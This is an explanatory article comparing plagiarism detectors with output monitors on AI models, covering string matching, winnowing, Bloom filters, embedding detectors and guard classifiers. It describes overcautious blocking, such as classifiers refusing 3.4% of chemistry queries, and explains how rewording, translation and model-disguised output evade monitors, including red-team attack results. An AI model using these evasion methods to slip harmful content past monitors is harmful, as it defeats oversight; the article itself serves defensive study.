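# What plagiarism detection teaches about monitoring AI outputs for disguised harmful content

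## What do plagiarism detectors and output monitors each do?

Plagiarism detection is the search, now done mostly by computer, for text that a writer has taken from elsewhere without credit. Universities use it to check essays and theses, and publishers use it to check manuscripts. Output monitors are a newer kind of system. Companies that offer AI models to the public use them to check what a model writes while it is in use and hold back responses that break a policy, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons.

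Plagiarism detectors and output monitors both have to catch disguised material. A student can reword a borrowed page until no sentence matches the original, and a user can get a model to put forbidden material into words that look harmless. Plagiarism researchers have worked on the problem for longer, and in public. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, held yearly plagiarism competitions from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025. The two fields have recently begun to overlap. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) announce a plagiarism task alongside a new one in which entrants label a model's reasoning and its final answer as safe or unsafe.

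### From a suspicious essay to a report

*State-of-the-art in detecting academic plagiarism* (Meuschke and Gipp, 2013) divides detectors into external and intrinsic ones. An external detector compares a suspicious document with a reference corpus, a collection of texts the writer might have copied from. *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual sequence as source retrieval, then text alignment, then a clean-up that prepares the findings for a human reader.

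Comparing an essay closely with every page on the web would take too long, so a detector begins with source retrieval, which picks a few documents to compare. In the 2014 competition, hired writers had composed the essays by searching a corpus of half a billion English web pages and reusing what they found. A typical entry cut the essay into chunks, picked out words that were frequent in a chunk but rare elsewhere, used them as search queries, and downloaded the results whose previews overlapped with the essay. The detector that found the most true sources recovered 59% of them, but it downloaded more than 5,000 documents per essay. Two others recovered just under half with about a dozen downloads. Text alignment examines only the retrieved documents, so it can't find a source that retrieval missed.

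Retrieval has since improved, though on a smaller corpus. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had language models write 200 fake scientific papers, each from two to four real ones, and hid the sources among 100,000 articles. The best system placed 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred, compared with 58% and 78% for a standard keyword-ranking formula. These figures slightly overstate the systems' performance, because the organisers chose fake papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources.

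Text alignment then compares the suspicious document with one candidate source and marks the passages that correspond. It starts from seeds, small matches such as a shared run of characters or a pair of similar sentences. Some seeds arise by chance, and a copied page may produce dozens of them, so the detector merges seeds that lie close together in both documents into longer passages and discards passages that remain very short. The 2014 winner used whole sentences as seeds, accepted a pair when two measures of shared vocabulary both exceeded 0.33, merged neighbours, and dropped anything under 150 characters. It found 88% of the copied text, and 88% of what it marked was copied.

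Plagiarism detectors have kept the same basic structure while their components have changed. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which all four teams still split documents into sentences and kept the sentence pairs that passed a similarity cut-off. Most then merged neighbouring matches. Several teams, however, compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), where earlier detectors had compared words. The organisers also designed a fifth of the document pairs to contain paragraphs that a language model had reworded without taking anything from the other document. Flagging these paragraphs counted as an error, because plagiarism is uncredited reuse, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

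The retrieval stage can return many innocent documents, but the alignment stage must be more selective. *STEREO* (2021), a large study of text reuse in scientific papers, tuned its alignment to produce few false matches, even if that meant missing some true ones. The final output is a report of paired passages, which a person has to read because even a properly cited quotation matches its source perfectly. Meuschke and Gipp say bluntly that no system can reliably identify plagiarism without human review.

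Intrinsic detection uses only the suspicious document, with no reference corpus. The detector looks for passages whose style differs from the rest, since someone else may have written them. In PAN's current version of this task, entrants must find every position in a text where the writing style changes. This method can flag a borrowed passage even when the source is offline or lost, but it cannot identify the source, and legitimate co-authorship can produce the same changes in style.

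### Inside an output monitor

Most output monitors are built around a guard model, a language model or smaller classifier trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Some operators instead prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems of both kinds and found that the best of each caught between 93% and 96% of undisguised harmful texts. The test covers the kind of content and the intent behind it. A monitor's job does not include checking whether a harmful instruction would work.

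Monitors differ in what they take as input. The simplest read only the response, so they can miss harmful content that is unintelligible or looks innocent without the request, such as a response written in code words the user has defined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replaced separate request and response classifiers with a single classifier that reads the response together with the request. Hired attackers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is about half the rate, although the estimate is rough because it rests on only two successes, and the two systems guarded different models. The combined classifier also needed 50% more computation.

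Output monitors also differ in when they check the text. A monitor that waits for the finished response can use the whole text, but users of chat services watch the words appear as the model writes them, so they have already seen everything by the time it is checked. A streaming monitor checks the response as it is being written. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, presents a monitor of each kind. Its streaming monitor rates every token (a word or piece of a word) as it arrives, while Anthropic's classifier processes tokens in batches.

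Unfinished text is hard to judge because a harmless opening may lead anywhere, and human labels usually apply to whole responses. To find where a response turned bad, the Qwen Team cut it off after each token and had several models continue it. They marked the first point at which at least 85% of the continuations were labelled unsafe or borderline and a second model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. False alarms also accumulate, because one trigger anywhere flags the whole response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the same rule to score streaming monitors in its comparisons. Anthropic averaged one classifier's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training so that a single odd token could not get a harmless answer flagged.

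An output monitor normally produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it flags the text. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for material that some services would allow and others would not. It counts this material as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

A flag can stop the response or send the exchange to a slower, better classifier. Anthropic's January 2026 system does both. A first classifier, which uses the guarded model's internal activity and takes very little compute, checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second, larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Plagiarism detection saves compute in the same way, by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first selects. Both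 have the same weakness, because the second check never examines what the first one misses.

### Counting the errors

The same few measures apply to both fields. In an invented example, a detector checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are true cases (plagiarised, or in breach of the policy) and 900 are innocent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

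Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are true cases, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the detector flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. A third of the flags in the table are wrong even with a false positive rate of 5%, and that share grows as true cases become rarer.

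Raising the threshold removes flags from both rows. Precision usually goes up and recall goes down, so a recall figure means little without the number of false alarms that came with it. Waibl and colleagues argue that buyers of monitors should weigh delay and price alongside detection, because the system that detects best may be too slow or too expensive to run. The 0.05% in Anthropic's trial is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it measures neither precision nor recall.

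### Where the two jobs part

A plagiarism detector tests a relation between two texts. If it reports that a passage in an essay shares its content with a passage in a book, a reader can put the two side by side and check. An output monitor tests a single text against a policy, and someone had to choose the policy. How much hangs on the choice is plain from the Qwen Team's results on two public sets of labelled requests, which they scored by F1, a single figure out of 100 that combines precision and recall. On the stricter set, their largest model reached 91.4 when it counted controversial cases as unsafe and 76.0 when it counted them as safe. On the more permissive set the order flipped, to 68.8 and 81.3. Nothing about the model had changed except its treatment of the borderline. (Disagreement of this sort was milder for responses than for requests.)

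A plagiarism detector usually has a reference corpus, and its power depends on the source being in it. A monitor often has no corpus to search, and since models compose their responses afresh, a harmful response may resemble nothing that anyone has stored. Intrinsic plagiarism detection also works without a corpus, but it looks for a break between one part of a text and the rest, and a response that is harmful throughout may not contain one. Copyright is an exception, because the Qwen policy forbids reproducing protected works without permission, which is a question about a source. It is also the only category the report singles out as hard for the guard model to identify, and the report attributes this to the rarity of examples.

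Plagiarism detectors and output monitors also differ in speed and scale. One of the two retrieval systems that tied for the best balance of precision and recall in 2014 took almost 40 hours to process 99 essays. A university may tolerate that delay, but a monitor has to answer while the user waits. Plagiarism detectors check a modest number of documents against an enormous corpus, whereas a monitor on a popular service must check an enormous number of responses, nearly all of them harmless.

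A false match in a plagiarism report can start a misconduct case against a student, but an examiner reviews the match first and can dismiss it. When an output monitor automatically blocks a legitimate answer, the user loses it immediately, and some users are affected more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on an earlier Anthropic system, reports that the classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related user queries in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself had declined; the refusal rate for that generation across all production traffic was 0.38%. The safeguard against chemical weapons therefore burdened chemists far more than the average user. A university that misses a copied thesis can still act on it years later, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them.

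### Four disguises

Most of the disguises that plagiarism detectors and output monitors encounter are rewording, translation, reorganisation and changes of style, often in combination. *Plagiarism types and detection methods* (Amirzhanov, Turan and Makhmutova, 2025) separates verbatim copying from paraphrased, translated and idea-based plagiarism. Rewording and translation correspond to its paraphrased and translated categories. Rewording replaces words within the same language, while translation removes nearly all shared vocabulary at once.

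Reorganisation changes the order and grouping of the content. A writer may shuffle paragraphs, merge several sources into one passage, or spread one source over many. Change of style gives the text a different voice or genre, for example by turning a formal explanation into casual talk. Plagiarism surveys tend to count this as paraphrase, but it deserves separate treatment because intrinsic detection depends on differences in style, which a copyist can remove by rewriting everything in a consistent voice. Purely technical tricks, such as swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, fall outside the four. Software can undo many of them by standardising the characters before comparing texts.

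A plagiarist has to disguise the copied text or find a tool to do it, whereas a user trying to evade an output monitor can ask the monitored model to disguise its own output, which lowers the quality of its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attack techniques that break up the request and obscure the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They find the drop only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two techniques suggests that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

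## Why does string matching miss reworded text?

Early plagiarism detectors looked for strings, meaning runs of characters or words, that two texts share. Rewording a passage keeps its meaning but breaks up its strings, so the detector no longer finds a match. AI output filters that match strings miss reworded harmful content for the same reason. Both fields still use string matching because it takes little compute and catches every exact copy above a known length.

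### Counting shared n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. To compare two texts, a detector lists the different n-grams in each and counts how many appear on both lists. The Jaccard coefficient divides that count by the number of different n-grams on the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of n-grams, |A ∩ B| is the number they share, and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one of them. The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets).

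The table compares three sentences with an invented one, "The old bridge stayed closed for repairs after the winter floods." The invented sentence has eleven words and therefore nine 3-word n-grams, from "the old bridge" to "the winter floods".

| Second sentence | Shared 3-grams | Different 3-grams in total | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old bridge stayed shut for repairs after the winter floods. | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
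| Engineers shut the old bridge to mend damage from flooding last winter. | 1 | 18 | 0.06 |
| The old bridge stayed open for traffic after the winter floods. | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |

Replacing one word with a synonym halves the score, because "closed" appears in three of the nine 3-grams and all three change. The full paraphrase shares only "the old bridge" with the original. The last sentence contradicts the original but scores about five times as high as the paraphrase. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would therefore also catch the contradiction and many unrelated sentences about old bridges.

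Changing n does not solve this. With single words, the paraphrase's score rises to 0.22, but the contradiction's rises to 0.67, and any two texts on the same topic share many single words. Longer n-grams seldom match by chance, so a match is more convincing, but each one is more likely to include a changed word. Switching to 5-grams lowers the score in the first row from 0.50 to 0.17, even though only one word was replaced with a synonym.

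The coefficient also understates partial copying when the source is long. If a student copies one page of a 300-page book, the union contains every n-gram in the book, so the score is close to zero. Detectors that look for partial copying therefore search for individual runs of matching text.

### Winnowing

Searching a large collection for matching runs of text can require too much storage. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) presented a solution that plagiarism software still used years later in much the same form. The software first strips out spaces, punctuation and capital letters. It then lists every k-gram, here a run of k characters, and converts each one into a number called a hash. Different k-grams almost never produce the same hash, so two documents that share a hash almost certainly share a run of text. But a document has nearly as many k-grams as characters, and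 an index of all the hashes would take up more room than the documents. The software therefore has to keep only a small selection of the hashes, called the document's fingerprints.

Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work because adding one character at the start of a copied document shifts every k-gram by one place, so the selected hashes no longer line up with the original's. An older method kept the hashes that were divisible by some fixed number. This doesn't depend on position, but it leaves gaps of unpredictable size. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages with 50 as the divisor, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters contained no fingerprint, so anyone could have copied from it unnoticed.

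Winnowing slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one in a tie). Neighbouring windows overlap, so they usually have the same smallest hash, and winnowing keeps few hashes. The paper's example is a nine-word song lyric that comes to 21 characters after cleaning. It has 17 k-grams of five characters each, and with a window of four, winnowing keeps five of their hashes.

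The method catches every shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters. A run of that length contains exactly w k-grams, enough to fill one window, so two documents that share it both contain a window with the same w hashes in the same order. The software chooses the fingerprint using only the hashes in the window, so it picks the same one in both documents and finds the match. The guaranteed length is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters for the song lyric. For the web pages, where k was 50 and w was 100, it was 149 characters, and the software kept only about 2% of the hashes.

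The value of k also sets the length of the shortest match winnowing can report. This limit is deliberate, because short runs of matching text are mostly idioms and stock phrases. Schleimer and colleagues observed informally that for each type of document there was some k at which matches usually meant copying, and that a slightly smaller k brought in many obvious false alarms. But the same limit lets paraphrase through. Once a writer has changed something in every stretch of k characters, no k-gram survives and the guarantee no longer applies.

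One of the three researchers had run MOSS, a plagiarism service used mainly for programming assignments, since 1997. By 2003, users had never reported a false match caused by colliding hashes, and every missed match had turned out to be a software bug or a user's misunderstanding. However, a "missed match" here means a shared string that the software failed to report, so the count would not include a student who understood a classmate's program and rewrote it in different code.

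MOSS can handle one kind of rewording. Before hashing a program, it replaces every variable name with the same symbol, so renaming variables doesn't hide copying. This works because a programming language's grammar shows which words are variable names and renaming is a single, predictable change. The equivalent for ordinary prose is lower-casing the text and stripping punctuation. Such cleaning removes only the disguises its designer has thought of, and English has far more ways to reword a sentence than any designer could list.

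### Bloom filters

A winnowing index records where each fingerprint came from, which a plagiarism examiner needs to know. An output monitor may only need to check whether a string occurs anywhere in a given corpus. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, does this with much less memory.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add a string, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the same positions and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the string was never added, because adding it would have set that bit to 1 and the software never resets bits. If all of them are 1, the string is probably in the corpus, although other strings may have set those bits. The filter therefore gives no false negatives but some false positives, which the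 designer can reduce by making the row longer.

The filter is guaranteed to recognize only the exact strings that were added to it. If one letter differs, the hash functions yield different positions and the lookup treats the string like any unrelated one. Adding the near-copies in advance is impractical because there are far too many. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from the original in at most two tokens. Most would be gibberish, but a filter cannot identify the ones a writer or a model might produce.

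### What plagiarists change

How much this matters depends on how people reword text, and on whether their changes are frequent enough to break up the matching strings. Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues (2013) examined both in *Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing*. For PAN's 2010 competition, the organisers had paid crowd workers to rewrite passages as a plagiarist would. The researchers took the 847 rewritten passages of 50 words or fewer, and three linguists labelled each change as one of 20 types.

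The types fall into four classes:

- changes to words, such as a different inflection, spelling or synonym;
- changes to structure, such as splitting a sentence or turning direct speech into reported speech;
- "semantics-based" changes, which express the same content in words that don't correspond one to one, as when "The scenery was altogether more tropical" becomes "which added to the tropical appearance";
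- miscellaneous changes, which cover reordering and the addition or deletion of words.

The linguists sometimes disagreed about the labels. When two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most changes were simple. Swapping a word or phrase for another of roughly the same meaning ("older trees" for "aging trees") accounted for 46% of all changes, and additions and deletions for another 13%. Semantics-based changes made up only 3%. Each passage had about 13 changes, or at least one for every four words on average, so a 5-word n-gram rarely survived. Because the crowd workers had been told to disguise the text, the team also labelled about 150 cases of real reuse, drawn from plagiarism reported online and from newspaper writing. Substitutions and additions or deletions were again the two most common types in both sources. Substitutions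 made up 36% of the changes in the online plagiarism cases and 27% in the newspaper writing.

The team then examined how well the competition's 17 detectors had done on these passages. Most matched some form of n-gram. The detector with the best combined score matched runs of five words, after sorting the words in each run alphabetically so that small changes in word order would not prevent a match. To find out which changes made detectors miss text, the team grouped the 847 passages by the combination of changes each contained. The table gives recall, the share of the plagiarised text that a detector found.

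| Passages | Best detector overall | Highest recall by any detector |
|---|---|---|
| All cases in the competition | 69% | 71% |
| All cases reworded by hand | 18% | 27% |
| The 847 short passages reworded by hand | 2% | 13% |
| Short passages with many untouched fragments | 19% | 40% |
| Short passages with many semantics-based changes | 0% | 8% |

The competition's overall figures are high because 40% of its cases were exact copies and a program had produced most of the others, for example by shuffling words or swapping in synonyms. On passages that people had reworded, the leading detector's recall was only about a quarter of its overall figure. Recall fell further on the 847 passages partly because they were short, and short passages are harder to find regardless of wording.

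Semantics-based changes lowered detection most, but comparing the last two rows exaggerates their effect. The passages with many untouched fragments contained about eight changes each, while those with many semantics-based changes contained between 13 and 14, so the two groups differ in the amount of change as well as the kind. Three other groups, in which reordering, additions or deletions, and small changes of phrasing stood out, allow a fairer comparison because their passages contained about 14 changes each. The highest recall in those groups was between 10% and 17%, compared with 8% for semantics-based changes. This suggests that the kind of change matters as well as the amount, though the gap is narrow. The study can't isolate the effect of synonyms, because 96% of the passages contained some.

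Two detectors in the competition show that looser matching finds more reworded text but also flags more innocent text. Both plotted the matches between two documents as dots on a grid and looked for clusters. One compared raw strings of 16 characters and found 3% of the short reworded passages. The other dropped common words, reduced the rest to their stems and compared them one at a time. It found 13%, the best result of all. But over the whole competition, its precision was 18%, against 91% for the stricter detector. Most of what the looser one flagged was innocent, for the same reason that matching single words gave the contradictory sentence about the bridge a high score.

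### Filters on what a model writes

Language models memorise some passages of their training data and can reproduce them. Companies worry about this because the passages may be copyrighted or contain private details, and string matching was the obvious remedy. By 2022 GitHub's Copilot, which completes programmers' code, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions if they matched public code for about 150 characters.

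In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested whether such filters work. GitHub had not published its algorithm, so they built a stricter filter called MemFree. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether the ten-token run ending in that token is in a Bloom filter of the training data. If it is, MemFree rules the token out and the model picks another. The team stored only runs that occurred repeatedly, which are the ones a model is most likely to memorise. This reduced the Bloom filter for an 800-gigabyte training set from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6, but it also means that MemFree can't recognise the runs they left out.

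MemFree worked as designed, but the models still copied memorised text. The filter removes only the token that would complete a forbidden run of ten, so the nine tokens before it stay and the model can return to the memorised text straight afterwards. The output can then differ from the original by only about one token in ten, and a human reader would still call it a copy. MemFree made outputs less similar to the original on average, but some close copies remained, many of them lists of numbers. Copilot's filter let through text that differed from its source only in capitals, spacing or small errors, even when the user wasn't trying to get around it. Ippolito and colleagues pointed out that plagiarism research had dealt with such near-copies for years, and suggested borrowing its techniques.

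Later measurements show how much copying an exact test overlooks. Cooper and colleagues gave models the opening of a passage from their training data and calculated the probability that the model would continue it as in the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B, a 2023 model, had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation. Including two slightly different continuations raised the total to 36%. In a larger test, they counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least one in a thousand. Of the Wikipedia passages they tried on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, 1.42% were extractable when only exact copies counted and 2.57% when small differences were allowed. For some passages, allowing these differences raised the probability from zero to over 85%.

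The second figure in each comparison is a minimum because the search used to calculate it misses some near-copies. Calculating the chance of an exact copy takes a single pass through the model, but nobody can add up the chances of a trillion near-copies. Cooper and colleagues instead searched for the most likely continuations and counted those close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by plain sampling could take around 100,000 samples.

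Inexact copies can also infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar. Lemley and Cooper consider the near-copies that researchers have extracted from models close enough to infringe. Filtering out exact matches therefore reduces a company's legal risk but doesn't remove it.

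### BloomScrub and its guarantee

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a more recent filter that rewrites text when it finds a match.

1. The operator takes the corpus to be protected, evens out its spacing, punctuation and capitals, and adds every run of 25 characters to a Bloom filter.
2. The model writes a complete response.
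3. The software looks up every run of 25 characters in the response. Where neighbouring runs all match, it joins them into one quotation, so that 26 matches in a row make a quotation of 50 characters.
4. If the longest quotation reaches a limit set by the operator, a second model receives the response with a list of the offending quotations and instructions to reword them.
5. The software checks the new version, and the cycle repeats up to a maximum number of times.
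6. If a long quotation still remains, the system can abstain, which means that it discards the response and sends a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on NewsSpan, a set of 28,000 *New York Times* articles. They first trained a model further on those articles, which presumably made it copy more, and then asked it to continue each article from its opening. Without a filter, the longest run it copied from a true continuation was 542 characters. BloomScrub cut this to 54, and to 41 with abstention. Telling the model not to reproduce protected text left the figure at 542. The rewriting did little harm to the content, since answers to factual questions about the articles scored 47.8 out of 100, compared with 47.9 before.

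In the same test, MemFree cut the longest copied run to 73 characters, which is almost as good on that measure. But the longest run counts only exact matches, so it misses near-copies, just as the filters it evaluates do. Zhang and colleagues also counted the single-character edits separating each output from the original. By that count, MemFree's outputs had barely changed and BloomScrub's had changed much more, because BloomScrub's second model rewrites whole passages, while MemFree swaps one token at a time.

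The guarantee depends on the last step, abstention. Without it, 10.9% of the responses on NewsSpan still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters from somewhere in the corpus. With it, none did, which implies that the system refused at least one request in ten at that limit. Some of those refusals would have been pointless, because many of the long quotations that remained after rewriting contained names. The full name of one church in the researchers' second set of articles is 62 characters long.

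With abstention switched on, BloomScrub certifies that a response contains no quotation from the corpus longer than the limit. The certificate covers only the wording of texts that the operator has put into the filter. Because the system handles a match by rewording it, a response can repeat the substance of an entire article and still pass. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the system to preserve facts, which American copyright law generally leaves free for anyone to use. They also say that paraphrased copying may still infringe and that nobody yet knows how to certify its absence.

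The same design would backfire in a monitor for harmful content. A newspaper that complains about copying objects largely to the reuse of its wording, so rewording resolves much of the complaint, but a ban on weapons instructions applies however they are worded. If an operator pointed BloomScrub at a corpus of forbidden instructions, the rewriting step would turn a response that a string filter could recognise into one that the filter would miss. A monitor could use only the detection half of the system, and it would have to block any matching response or send it for review.

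### What exact matching still does well

Exact matching is reliable when the operator wants to control the wording itself. The clearest case is secrets such as passwords, access keys and account numbers, which become useless if paraphrased because every character must be right. Different spacing or encoding may hide a secret from the filter, but cleaning the text first can undo the simpler changes. Exact matching also works well for long quotations, because winnowing and Bloom filters both guarantee finding any quotation above a known length, and for texts that circulate unchanged, such as a leaked document or a known piece of malicious code.

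A hit in these jobs is also easy to act on. A reviewer can see that two 150-character strings are identical without interpreting what they mean, and Ippolito and colleagues still recommend exact tests as an efficient check for obvious memorisation. The lookups are fast enough to run on every token as the model writes. An operator can therefore put an exact filter in front of a slower monitor with little added delay, as long as responses with no match still go to the slower monitor, because a miss shows only that the response doesn't repeat a stored string.

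Even string matching has to allow for innocent matches. The most common repeated strings that Schleimer and colleagues found on the web included navigation menus and legal disclaimers. In programming courses, students legitimately hand in code that their instructor supplied, so MOSS fingerprints the instructor's code beforehand and discards any match with it. An output filter needs a similar list of permitted strings, including software licences, standard legal notices and long official names, or it will keep blocking text that everyone is free to repeat.

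## How do semantic detectors recognise the same content in other words?

"Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" give the same advice without a word in common. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, uses the pair to show how little a paraphrase may share with its original. A semantic detector compares the meanings of words and sentences, so it can connect the two even though counting matching strings cannot. Researchers have built such detectors in several ways, and the later methods generally catch more but need more computing power.

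### From dictionaries to embeddings

The oldest approach looks words up in a hand-built hierarchy of concepts, in which "poodle" sits beneath "dog" and "dog" beneath "animal". Amirzhanov and colleagues describe one way to use it, the Wu-Palmer measure, which scores two concepts by the position of their nearest common ancestor:

similarity = 2 × depth of the ancestor / (depth of the first concept + depth of the second)

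In their example, "plagiarism" and "copying" share the ancestor "intellectual theft". If that ancestor were four levels down and the two words five, the similarity would be 8/10, or 0.8. The lookup takes very little computation, and it catches a writer who swaps "closed" for "shut". But many words have several senses, and the hierarchy doesn't show which one a writer meant. In Wahle's example, "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about a tied-up boat. A dictionary also helps little when the words of a paraphrase don't correspond one-to-one with those of its source.

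Word embeddings replace the hand-built hierarchy with numbers computed from a large body of text. GloVe, a set of embeddings from 2014, gives each word a list of 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Semantic Similarity and Overlap Ratio Optimized for Generated Plagiarism Detection*, average the lists of all the words in a sentence to get one list, or vector, for the whole sentence. They then compare two sentences by cosine similarity:

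cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, because the vectors point the same way, even though the second is twice as long.

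Averaging word vectors is fast, but it discards word order, so "the editor sued the author" and "the author sued the editor" get identical vectors. Opposites such as "open" and "closed" also tend to have similar vectors, because they appear in similar contexts. When compared with "the bridge stayed closed", "the bridge stayed open" can therefore score almost as high as a true paraphrase.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a word's vector from the sentence around it, so "bank" no longer has the same vector beside "money" as beside "boat". But its raw output works poorly for comparing sentences. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested it on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Averaged BERT vectors had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings, compared with 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors.

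Reimers and Gurevych raised the figure to 75 by training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. During training, the same network turned each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier predicted the label from the two vectors and their difference. The vectors therefore had to contain the information the classifier needed to tell a contradiction from an implication. The extra training took less than 20 minutes.

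### Embedding separately or reading together

Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a vector separately and compares only the vectors. Alternatively, a model can take both sentences at once and output a similarity score. This lets it compare the sentences word by word, but it has to run again for every pair.

Reimers and Gurevych calculated how long it takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. If BERT reads each pair together, it needs 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor of the time. Embedding each sentence separately takes 10,000 runs and about five seconds, and the cosine comparisons add a hundredth of a second. A detector can also store the vectors of its reference corpus and reuse them for every new document.

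Separate embedding loses little accuracy on familiar material but more on unfamiliar topics. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the larger version of BERT scored 88.8 when it processed pairs together, and the Sentence-BERT equivalent scored 86.1. A harder test used arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, and counted two arguments as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. With training on all three topics, the two methods scored almost the same. When the researchers trained on two topics and tested on the third, processing pairs together scored 60.3 and separate embedding scored 53.1. Separate embedding has to place an argument about an unfamiliar subject correctly without any information about the text it will be compared with.

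Most detectors therefore use a fast method to pick candidate pairs and analyse only those pairs jointly. This risks missing reworded copies if the fast method relies on wording. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Team jr at Generative Plagiarism Detection 2025*, kept a sentence pair only if it passed two tests of shared vocabulary and shared three-character strings, and then used BERT to analyse the remaining pairs. On a large test of model-written paraphrase, the system found 12% of the copied text. BERT might have recognised many of the heavily reworded sentences, but the filters had already removed them.

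### One detector, step by step

*Efficient Plagiarism Detection via Sentence Embeddings and FAISS-based Retrieval* (Tang, Hu and Han, 2025) describes a simple detector that uses separate embedding throughout.

1. **Split.** The software cuts each document into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It groups them into windows of six sentences, and each window starts two sentences after the previous one (sentences 1 to 6, then 3 to 8, then 5 to 10). The overlap gives a copied passage a good chance of filling most of some window, wherever it begins.
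2. **Embed.** A pretrained model called E5 turns every window into a vector. It also produces one vector for the whole document.
3. **Narrow the search.** The software compares the whole-document vectors and keeps the five closest source documents. This step cut the running time from over 30 hours to under three.
4. **Compare.** For each window of the suspicious document, the software finds the five source windows with the highest cosine similarity. It uses FAISS, a program library for finding close vectors quickly.
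5. **Apply a threshold.** It discards every match with a cosine below 0.83.
6. **Merge.** It traces the remaining windows back to their positions in the text and joins any that overlap or lie within 30 characters of each other. The result is a list of passages with their sources.

With a six-sentence window, the detector may miss a single borrowed sentence, because one sentence changes the window's vector too little to push the similarity score over the threshold. Shorter windows would catch it, but they give the model less context and produce more chance matches.

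The threshold of 0.83 applies only to E5. *Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2025) used two other embedding models on the same competition data, accepting sentence pairs with a cosine above 0.35 for one model and above 0.50 for the other. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 would have counted as a match under either setting, but Tang and colleagues would have rejected it. An operator who replaces the embedding model therefore has to set the threshold again.

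### Paraphrase without a source

Before 2025, much of the work on model-written paraphrase addressed the separate problem of telling whether a machine had reworded a text at all. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, had two language models reword paragraphs from Wikipedia, student theses and scientific articles. Fifty people then judged whether single paragraphs were original or machine-paraphrased. They were right 82% of the time about a commercial tool that swaps in synonyms, but only 53% about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, when guessing would have given 50%. The best automatic detector, GPT-3 itself, reached an F1 score of 66%.

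Machines have since improved at this. In Wahle's later dissertation, models trained to distinguish types of paraphrase were 89.6% accurate on plagiarism cases from Wikipedia, compared with 78.4% for people. On scientific papers, the models were 66.5% accurate and people 55.7%.

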